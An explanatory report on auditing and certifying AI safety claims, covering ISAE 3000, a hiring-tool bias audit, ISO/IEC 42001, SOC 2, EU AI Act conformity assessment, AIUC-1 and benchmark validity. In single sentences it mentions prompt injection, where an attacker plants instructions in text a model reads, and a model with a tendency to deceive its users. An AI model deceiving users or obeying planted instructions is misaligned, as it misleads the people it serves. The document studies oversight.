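# Independent assurance and certification of AI safety claims

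## What an independent assurance opinion is

In independent assurance of AI safety claims, an outside auditor examines a company's claim about its AI system and states a conclusion for other people to rely on. The practice comes from accountancy, where investors and lenders cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so an independent auditor inspects them and signs an opinion in a standard form. Similar services for AI are already on sale. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on an assurance certification for AI systems. The question is whether an auditor can sign the same kind of opinion about the safety of an AI system.

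An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with the software, settings and safeguards around it. The Australian Accounting Standards Board's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* adopts the OECD's definition, in which an AI system infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

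### What a financial audit promises

Under *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), an auditor gives an opinion only on whether a company's managers prepared its financial statements, in all material respects, according to a particular accounting framework. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of the statements' users. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements contain no material misstatement.

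The opinion gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well. It also does not rule out every error. Managers may withhold records, and a forged document may deceive the auditor, who has no power of search and is not an expert in authenticating documents. The auditor also has to finish the work in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. A material misstatement discovered later does not by itself prove that the auditor did a bad job. But IFAC does not let auditors use these limits to excuse settling for unpersuasive evidence.

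On its face, "This AI system is safe" is more like a promise that a company will survive than an opinion on its accounts, because it is about what the system will do in future, often with users and inputs that nobody has seen yet. A claim about the past would be closer to the accounts, for example that a developer ran certain tests on a certain version of the system, followed a published method, and reported the results correctly.

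### The five roles in ISAE 3000

Auditors use a general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), for subjects other than historical financial information, such as sustainability reports and statements that a company complies with a regulation. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the standard and national bodies adopt it, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2015).

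The standard separates the underlying subject matter, which is the thing being measured, from the subject matter information, which is the result of measuring it against criteria. The auditor obtains sufficient appropriate evidence and then expresses a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in the information.

Harver, for example, sells an AI hiring platform that assesses candidates' personality, cognitive abilities and job skills and gives each a Matching Score. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly independent "bias audit" of automated tools that substantially assist or replace hiring decisions. On 4 November 2025, BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, gave its opinion on Harver's bias tests (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2025).

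Harver counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the 46th percentile. By that measure, the platform selected 92.6% of 95 men and 85.0% of 187 women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, as PwC explains in the published results for its own hiring tool. For women on Harver's platform, it was 0.918. The underlying subject matter is how the platform treats different groups, and the subject matter information is the table of rates and ratios.

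| Role in ISAE 3000 | What the party does | In the Harver engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the underlying subject matter | Harver |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the information | Harver, which ran the tests in October 2025 |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms with the auditor | Apparently Harver, to which BABL AI addressed its opinion |
| Practitioner (the auditor) | Gathers evidence and states a conclusion | BABL AI |
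| Intended users | Make decisions on the basis of the information | Employers that use the platform; arguably also applicants and city officials |

Every engagement needs at least a responsible party, an auditor and intended users. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party can be one of the intended users but not the only one. Within these limits, one company may hold several roles. Harver, for example, seems to hold three.

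### Who measures, and what counts as evidence

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the subject matter, and the auditor concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject matter and reports the result. A developer cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation by signing a statement of responsibility afterwards. In an attestation, the developer also needs a reasonable basis for its figures other than the auditor's check.

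The Harver engagement was an attestation. BABL AI's staff inspected documents and samples of the test data, interviewed employees and watched some of the analysis, but Harver ran the tests. In a case study on the UK government's website, BABL AI defends this arrangement because it takes less time and money than having auditors do the testing, and because it reduces the auditors' liability. The second reason benefits the auditor more than the reader. Shea Brown, BABL AI's founder and chief executive, writes in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026) that a direct engagement is more thorough than an attestation, and is what companies typically need when they want to show an outside audience real diligence.

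ISAE 3000 defines evidence as the information the auditor uses in arriving at the conclusion. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it and appropriate if its quality is good enough, and it is ordinarily persuasive rather than conclusive. For an AI system, the auditor can gather evidence through tests of detail or tests of control. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of a credit model that may be biased by gender. In a test of detail, the auditor could resubmit an application with only the gender changed and see whether the decision changes. In a test of control, the auditor could review the records of how the developer removed gender from the training data. ICAEW warns that for machine learning, tests of detail alone may not be enough to establish whether the system works correctly, and it directs auditors towards tests of control in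 such cases.

An auditor's conclusion depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which an impact ratio below 0.8 signals possible discrimination. In Harver's results, men of two or more races had a ratio of 0.750. BABL AI still gave this part of the audit a "pass", because its criterion required Harver to provide a justification for any ratio below 0.8. The group had only eight men, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.875, so the low figure may mean very little. But the "pass" does not mean that every group met the four-fifths rule, and BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

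### When the auditor must decline

An auditor cannot accept every request. The team must be competent, there must be no reason to doubt its independence, and the auditor has to establish beforehand that:

- the parties' roles are suitable;
- the subject matter is identifiable and open to consistent measurement;
- the criteria are suitable (a condition with its own tests) and the intended users can see them;
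- the evidence for a conclusion is likely to be obtainable;
- the conclusion will appear in a written report;
- the engagement has a rational purpose.

To assess an engagement's purpose, the auditor considers who chose the criteria, what the company wants to leave out and why, and whether the company means to inappropriately attach the auditor's name to something.

If one of these conditions is not met and the parties cannot fix it, the auditor must refuse the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. In that case, the report may not refer to ISAE 3000. The auditor must also refuse if the company restricts the work so tightly that the auditor expects to issue a disclaimer. Criteria or subject matter that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are equally unsuitable for limited assurance, so offering this lower level does not solve the problem.

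ISAE 3000 does allow an auditor to take on just one aspect of the subject matter if only that aspect has suitable criteria, though the report may have to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The Harver audit is similarly narrow. It covers race and gender, the categories Local Law 144 calls for, and Harver did not measure nine others, including age and disability. An auditor who doubts that anyone can show a system to be "safe" may still be able to accept an engagement on one well-defined part of that claim.

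### Testing, consulting, agreed-upon procedures and certification

People use "assurance" loosely. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy but applies it to any process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, from risk assessments to mathematical proofs. It also says that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware explains that her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because some jurisdictions regulate the term "assurance". Harver's platform shows how assurance in the strict sense differs from related practices.

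Testing produces measurements. Harver's staff were testing when they computed selection rates, and an outside laboratory computing the same rates would also be testing. Assurance begins when an independent auditor judges whether such results are good enough evidence for a claim and writes a conclusion.

A consultant would advise Harver on how to change its scoring to improve the ratios. An auditor who did this would later be judging the effects of their own advice, which is a "self-review" threat to objectivity under the accountants' code of ethics. Large firms sell both services. In August, Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded AI offering that combines advisory and assurance work, so a reader who sees an audit firm's name next to an AI product needs to find out which service the firm provided.

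In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, Harver and the auditor would agree on the steps in advance, such as recomputing every impact ratio from the raw data. The auditor would carry out those steps and report the figures without drawing any conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides which procedures to perform and may have to add more if they find something unexpected.

Certification ends in a decision that something meets a published standard. The usual AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation manages AI. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution distinguishes testing, which covers products, from certification, which covers organisations. However, a newer standard for AI agents, AIUC's AIUC-1, leads to a certificate for an individual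 product. According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised under the scheme, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman independently collects audit evidence. AIUC therefore wrote the standard, tests against it and makes the certification decision, and it also sells insurance for AI agents. KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an internal agent that interviews its staff. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG, quoted by CFO Dive, called it "evidence of rigor" that gives no immunity from risk.

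### The argument for extending the model

The case for carrying assurance over from accounts to AI safety comes down to six premises:

1. The claim has a defined subject matter, such as one version of a system in one kind of use.
2. Suitable criteria exist for measuring it.
3. There is a threshold that separates errors that matter to readers from errors that do not.
4. The auditor can obtain enough good evidence.
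5. The auditor is independent of the developer and competent in both assurance and the technology.
6. The auditor can write a report that readers understand and can rely on for the decisions they face.

If all six premises hold for a claim, an auditor can give an opinion on it in the same sense as an opinion on accounts. This argument is a reconstruction from ISAE 3000's conditions and from what advocates of AI assurance argue, though neither the standard nor the advocates present it in quite this form. Later sections test each premise.

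For Harver's claim about its bias tests, all six premises are at least arguable. The argument is harder to make for frontier AI, starting with the first premise. A hiring platform has one main use, but a general-purpose model has more uses than its developer can list. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, speaking at the conference that ICAEW reported on, said that nobody can evaluate a system without being absolutely clear about its exact use case. He described the performance evaluations in OpenAI's system cards (its published summaries of model tests) as useful but very generic.

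*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, May 2026) makes the strongest case for extending existing assurance standards to AI. Brown accepts the common objection that AI systems are more dynamic and complex than balance sheets, but argues that an audit's credibility comes from the relationship between a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the subject. ISAE 3000 already sets out who plays which role, what independence requires and how the auditor reports, so he thinks designing AI assurance from scratch wastes time and is likely to produce something weaker. He writes that "the container was ready; the contents were not" when European regulators borrowed the ISAE 3000 model for audits of platform algorithms.

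Brown's firm sells AI audits under ISAE 3000 and, by his own account, lobbied the European Commission to adopt that approach, so he has a commercial stake in its adoption. But his description of the standard is accurate, and he acknowledges several gaps. Criteria for technical claims are mostly undeveloped. Nobody has settled how concepts like sufficient evidence and material misstatement apply to a system whose outputs vary from run to run, or how many outputs make an adequate sample. Few people have both audit training and the technical skill to evaluate AI.

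Those gaps affect premises two to five, so "contents" understates them. Under the standard, an auditor should decline an engagement that lacks suitable criteria or obtainable evidence. Brown has a partial reply, since the rules let an auditor use criteria developed for a single engagement. BABL AI did so for Harver, noting that generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms do not exist. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) had reported the same lack of defined norms nearly two years earlier. But as Brown acknowledges, an auditor who uses custom criteria must show that they are suitable.

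Brown expects the gaps to close, as they did in other fields. Sustainability reporting is the best precedent. Auditors worked on sustainability reports under ISAE 3000 for years, and the subject now has its own standard, ISSA 5000, effective for reporting periods from 15 December 2026 (FM magazine, *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*). But auditors of AI behaviour mostly lack the kind of criteria available to sustainability auditors, which Brown calls "mature and widely accepted".

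Brown also explains why ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which he finds useful, cannot fill this gap. A certificate shows that an organisation's system for managing AI conforms to the standard. A company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model, and an audit of its management system will not catch that.

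## Whether the audit covers procedures, a system or a whole company

A developer that calls its AI "safe" could mean that it follows careful procedures, that one of its systems behaves well in a particular use, or that the company as a whole creates little risk. An auditor has to know which of these it means, because evidence that supports one claim may do little to support the others.

In Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, a fictional lender called SmartLoan uses an app that predicts how likely an applicant is to repay. Depending on the score, the app approves the loan, rejects it or refers it to staff. SmartLoan might make any of these claims:

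| Subject matter | SmartLoan's claim | If the claim is true | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | "We test every new version of the app for bias before release." | Staff run the tests and keep the results | Whether the tests are good enough to find bias, and what staff do when they find it |
| One system in one use | "Version 4 approves men and women with similar finances at nearly the same rate." | Version 4 treats these two groups alike when it scores loan applications | Other groups, other versions, and other harms such as leaks of bank data |
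| The company as a whole | "Nothing we build or run puts the public at serious risk." | Every model, data centre and decision process is under control | How anyone could measure this |

SmartLoan could run its tests faithfully and still miss a bias because the tests were too crude to find it. It could also have a fair app by luck, without any testing procedures. Most established certificates and reports cover procedures.

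### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) cover certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. UL asks the customer for documents such as governance policies, risk assessments, and records of how the customer developed and validated its models. If the management system conforms to the standard, UL issues a certificate and an assessment report.

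The certificate typically lasts three years. At least once a year, UL checks that the customer's controls still work, and it may inspect the customer's sites without warning. The customer must tell UL before deploying any material change that could affect conformity. Such changes include new models, parameters, training data, uses and suppliers. UL then decides whether to reassess the customer, attach conditions or suspend the certificate. If the customer fails to report a change, or UL finds that the change breaks conformity, the certificate is no longer valid and the customer must stop mentioning it in public.

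This is stricter than a yearly visit alone, but it relies on the customer to report its own changes. A developer that adjusts its models every week would also have to judge each week whether the adjustment was material.

UL's auditors may look at the records of individual AI systems, but UL certifies only the management system. Its terms rule out certifying safety or any AI product or output. They also cap UL's liability at the fees the customer paid.

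A certificate is unreliable if the certifier is incompetent, so outside bodies assess certifiers and confirm that they are fit to do the work, a process called accreditation. Certifiers of all kinds of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems and which accreditation bodies can use in their assessments. Because this certification market is new, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, stresses specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. Accreditors can also watch a certifier at work. For example, UL's customers must admit them as observers if UL considers it necessary.

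Accreditation makes it more likely that two certifiers would reach the same decision about the same company, but it does not widen what they examine. Compact notes that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover assurance of individual AI systems, and concludes that the two standards alone cannot provide the assurance that the EU AI Act requires.

### SOC 2 reports

American accountants examine the procedures of companies that provide outsourced services to other businesses, such as cloud providers, and issue System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 1 report covers controls relevant to the customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and a SOC 3 report covers the same topics for general readers.

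A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a stated period. Fini's *What Is the AIUC-1 Standard* identifies this as what distinguishes Type 2.

Suppose SmartLoan allows only two engineers to change the score at which its app rejects an applicant. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that the software enforces this restriction on, say, 30 June. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would sample the changes made over several months and check that one of the two engineers made each of them. The auditor would not assess whether the chosen score was sensible in either case. An opinion on "processing integrity" is also about the controls over processing, not the behaviour of the AI system.

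SOC 2 also predates many AI-specific risks. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. He adds that competition between audit firms for repeat business has threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

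European law comes closer to examining the system itself. Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, its developer will have to complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), this duty applies only to high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so a model of this kind does not need a conformity assessment just because it is powerful.

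Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. In seven of the eight, developers assess themselves. SmartLoan's app falls into this group. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, SmartLoan would:

- verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
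- compare the app's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems;
- verify that the way it designed the app, and the way it monitors the app after release, match the documentation.

SmartLoan would then sign a declaration of conformity on its own responsibility, keep it for ten years, and put the CE marking on the app. No outsider has to check any of this before release, so the CE marking on a credit-scoring app is not evidence of independent assurance.

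Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception. Their developer may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that support compliance with the law) or the "common specifications" that can replace them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU member state. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes this role. The notified body assesses both the developer's quality management system and the system's technical documentation. If a notified body was involved, its identification number appears next to the CE marking, so a buyer can tell which route the developer took.

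A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates* gives five years as the limit for AI in regulated products. Both can be renewed after a reassessment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system while the certificate is valid, and must approve any change that could affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. If it finds the system no longer meets the requirements, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. It must give reasons, and the developer can appeal.

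A different rule covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys (Annex I). The developer follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which then also covers the AI requirements. The EU amended this rule in July 2026. Under the new text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. However, some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards, and those manufacturers must now also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

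As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and the slow creation of national conformity assessment frameworks made compliance harder than expected.

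Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though developers of systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. SmartLoan could therefore release its app in November 2027 and never assess it under the Act if it never changed the design significantly.

The July amendments also make the European Commission's AI Office responsible for some outside assessments, including, with several exceptions, those of high-risk systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the developer pays them directly.

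### Certificates and tests for individual products

AIUC-1 also examines a product. It certifies AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file. According to Zeltser, the standard has more than 50 controls, and AIUC, the company behind it, repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. A buyer should learn more about an agent's behaviour from an AIUC-1 certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

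AIUC's standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. AIUC also accredits the scheme's auditors itself, so the scheme lacks the outside check that accreditation adds to ISO/IEC 42001. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the company find and fix gaps before the final audit, which puts it close to judging the results of its own advice.

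Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, since a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the one they use. He also suggests checking whether the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because AIUC-1 does not cover the management system around the agent.

Certifiers also treat audits of procedures and audits of AI systems as separate services. BSI certifies management systems, and it sells assessments that verify a developer's claims about an AI system's performance, bias and robustness.

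### When a certified company releases a harmful model

Suppose SmartLoan holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier and then releases a version of its app that wrongly rejects thousands of people from poorer districts. Brown's point about biased hiring models applies here too, because the certificate never covered the app's decisions. Whether the certifier made a mistake depends on how the harm happened.

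SmartLoan's staff may have skipped a bias test that the company's procedures required. In that case the management system failed, and the certifier has grounds to suspend the certificate. But the certifier visits once a year, so it might not find out for months.

The staff may instead have run every required test and missed the bias because the test data included few people from those districts. In that case, the procedures worked as described, and SmartLoan could reasonably keep its certificate while it corrects its data.

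Managers may also have seen the disparity, recorded it, and accepted it as part of doing business. This possibility is the most awkward for anyone relying on the certificate, because management system standards generally let a company decide how much risk it will accept, so SmartLoan's paperwork could still meet the standard. A rejected applicant would be unlikely to call the result responsible AI, but the certifier's job did not include judging SmartLoan's tolerance for this kind of harm.

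The certificate still has some value, because it makes skipped tests less likely and leaves records from which an investigator can work out what happened. Financial auditors similarly rely on a company's controls to decide how much other checking to do. But however good the controls look, auditors still have to check the figures themselves in every material account.

By the same logic, an auditor who gives an opinion on SmartLoan's app has to test the app. Compact similarly argues for combining tests of control with direct tests of the system, such as feeding the app difficult inputs and checking whether its outputs are consistent across different scenarios. Brown also wants checks on both governance and systems.

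Testing the app could have revealed the bias if the criteria required a comparison between districts. The test would still have covered only the app. That may be enough for a lender with one product, but a frontier developer has many models and systems, some of them unknown to outsiders.

### The four abstraction errors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error, which happens when someone treats one part of the company, or a simplified picture of it, as enough to judge the overall risk. They describe four ways this happens.

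**Portfolio blindness** occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A frontier developer may have several saved versions of a model, research models it never releases, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the company's main chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal agent with access to far more sensitive systems. Any scheme that lets the developer choose which product to submit, as AIUC-1 does, is open to this error.

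**Configuration drift** arises because a model's behaviour depends on the software and settings around it. Without changing the model, a developer can change its instructions, filters, tools, memory or monitoring thresholds, or the rules that decide which of several models answers a given user. If an auditor tests a copy of the system with a strict filter and the developer relaxes that filter for paying customers a week later, the results are still accurate for the tested configuration, but those customers no longer use it. The auditor therefore has to establish that the tested configuration matches the live one and will stay stable enough for the conclusion to hold. UL's terms require its customers to report such changes, whereas Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring.

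The third error is to assume that a system is safe if its parts are safe. Testing a model alone can make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but contribute to the same harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of smaller steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities, or even a tendency to deceive its users, may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

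**Mismatched security boundaries** occur when a company protects its public product well and its internal systems badly. At the public interface, the company may check users' identities, limit how much they can do and monitor for abuse. But someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. An auditor who looked only at the public interface could assess it accurately and still miss the larger danger of theft.

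### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that these errors are too predictable to treat as rare accidents, and that auditors should therefore treat the company as the most important level of analysis. An audit can still focus on one system, but the auditor should relate the findings to the whole company and list the assumptions under which the system is representative of it. They also point out that a model can cause harm without being released, so even a thorough audit of public products would miss some of the risk.

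In their proposal, the lead auditor combines evidence about three things: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. The hardware evidence is useful partly as a check on the company's honesty. If a company has much more computing power than its declared training runs and services use, it may have an undeclared large model, or may have lost track of its own activities. The governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else. For example, a risk assessment deserves less weight if the person who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

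The main objection to a wider scope is that it makes a precise opinion harder to give. ISAE 3000 requires a subject matter that is identifiable and that different people can measure consistently. The claim that "version 4 approves men and women at nearly the same rate" can meet that condition, but "this company manages its risks well" may not. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether weak protection against theft outweighs excellent filters against misuse, without either having made a mistake.

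Financial auditors give opinions on whole companies, so breadth alone cannot be the problem. They can do so because accounts are in money and accounting rules specify how to combine the figures of dozens of subsidiaries into one set of statements. AI risk has no common unit, and there is no agreed way to combine risks. If Brundage and colleagues are right that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, no method as simple as addition will work. That possibility is their best reason for auditing the whole company, but it is also a reason to expect the auditor's opinion to be vague.

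They concede that company-level analysis is hard to achieve in practice, and they call for research on a standard way to combine the evidence into an assessment of a company's risk. They propose four AI Assurance Levels and consider the two highest, which would give the most confidence about company-level risk, infeasible for now.

An auditor could avoid some of the difficulty by giving opinions on narrow claims about the whole company. For example, a developer might claim that a list includes every model it runs above a certain size, that its declared projects account for nearly all of its computing power, or that only named employees can copy the weights of its best model. An auditor could test each of these claims against records, much as financial auditors check that a company has recorded all of its debts.

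Together with separate opinions on the riskiest systems, such claims would reduce portfolio blindness and expose some weak security boundaries. They would help less with unsafe combinations of systems, because an auditor can confirm that a list of systems is complete without learning how they interact.

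## Turning "safe" and "robust" into criteria that can be checked

An auditor with a well-defined subject matter still needs criteria, meaning a rule for deciding whether the claim about it is true. Two auditors could test the same medical chatbot, find the same faults and still disagree about whether it is "safe", because they mean different things by the word. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept an engagement only if the criteria have five properties, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition defines roughly as follows:

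- Relevance: the resulting information helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: the information leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the information.

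Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria. The weight each property deserves is a matter of judgement, and criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the general public.

### Narrowing "our medical chatbot is safe"

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care, and a developer claims that its chatbot is safe. To make that claim checkable, the developer has to specify a population, a harm, a severity scale, a threshold, a test method and a version. Brown gives a similar example about fairness. Nobody can audit "the system is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance.

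The claim first specifies the population as adults in the UK who describe new symptoms in English, so the auditor knows whose conversations to test. But it no longer covers children or people who speak little English, who may be the patients the hospital worries about most. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, requires testers to declare the population before they interpret any result.

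How often a fault matters also depends on the population of requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with data on what people ask chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic content. Because hateful requests are also more common, the paper estimates about 7 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for hate and 1 for self-harm.

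The developer chooses missed emergencies as the harm, meaning cases in which the chatbot fails to send someone to emergency care when they need it. Doctors can judge whether a particular reply made this mistake. The claim now doesn't cover wrong doses or leaked medical records, and the developer may have chosen this harm because its chatbot handles emergencies well. ISAE 3000 suggests that an auditor who reports on one part of a subject consider whether the company is leaving out more significant parts with worse results.

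A chatbot could also avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to hospital, so the developer adds a limit on false alarms. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off: general-purpose models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

Next, it grades the severity of a delay in treatment. A level 3 delay could cause death or permanent injury, a level 2 delay could prolong an illness, and a level 1 delay causes only discomfort. Auditors can now consistently treat a missed heart attack differently from a missed sprain. But if the developer makes a claim only about level 3, a chatbot that often prolongs illnesses can still pass. The grades also involve value judgements that need to be justified. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished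 levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Once the developer adds thresholds, a test can prove the claim false. The developer now claims that the chatbot misses at most 1% of level 3 emergencies and sends at most 10% of people with minor complaints to emergency care. However, a 1% miss rate could still mean 100 missed cases among 10,000 people in serious danger, and the hospital may want a stricter limit. The developer might also have picked 1% because it already knew that its chatbot misses 0.9%.

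The test method uses 1,000 simulated conversations with patients in serious danger and 1,000 with patients who have minor complaints, and doctors grade the replies. Another auditor could repeat this test, but a simulated patient may describe chest pain more clearly than a frightened person would. Most AI tests have this weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

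The developer also has to specify details such as the exact instructions given to the chatbot. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an earlier benchmarking project. The rankings agreed poorly on 4 of 14 shared benchmarks, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and those of Desai and colleagues did not.

Finally, the developer names version 3.2 of the chatbot. The auditor can confirm that this is the version in the test, but the hospital's patients may be using version 3.3 a month later. The claim is now:

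> In a test on 1 October 2026, version 3.2 missed no more than 1% of 1,000 simulated emergencies that threatened death or permanent injury. It sent no more than 10% of 1,000 simulated patients with minor complaints to emergency care. All the simulated patients were adults in the UK who wrote in English.

| Property | "Our medical chatbot is safe" | The narrowed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Concerns what patients care about most, but is too vague to support a decision | Helps a hospital choose a chatbot for adults, but does not help a parent with a sick child |
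| Completeness | Seems to cover every harm but specifies none | Omits wrong doses, privacy and less severe harms |
| Reliability | Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions | Two auditors should get similar results if doctors agree on what counts as an emergency |
| Neutrality | The developer can define "safe" to suit itself | Depends on who chose the cases and the limits |
| Understandability | Readers will understand it in different ways | Clear to the hospital's doctors, though patients may still take it to mean "safe" |

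The developer can recover some completeness by adding similar claims about doses, privacy and children, each with its own test. The extra tests cost more money, and the hospital then has to weigh several results against each other.

"Robust" also needs a definition that can be checked. The developer has to say which changes in the input the chatbot should withstand, such as spelling mistakes or a patient who plays down their symptoms, and how far its advice may change as a result. For some systems and some small changes to the input, a mathematical certificate can replace sampling.

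### Whether a test measures what its name says

Developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its score is good evidence of what it is supposed to measure. The chatbot might get the same score every time on a multiple-choice exam about emergencies, but the exam could be measuring knowledge of textbooks rather than how the chatbot handles a confused patient. Such an exam would be reliable in ISAE 3000's sense but unsuitable as a criterion, because the score would not help the hospital decide.

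To test construct validity, Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely distinguished between models or were too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the principle from psychology that two tests of the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree more than tests of different traits do (discriminant validity). If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other.

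Safety benchmarks that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" frequently ranked models in nearly unrelated orders, and sometimes in opposite ones. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression that included both.

One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

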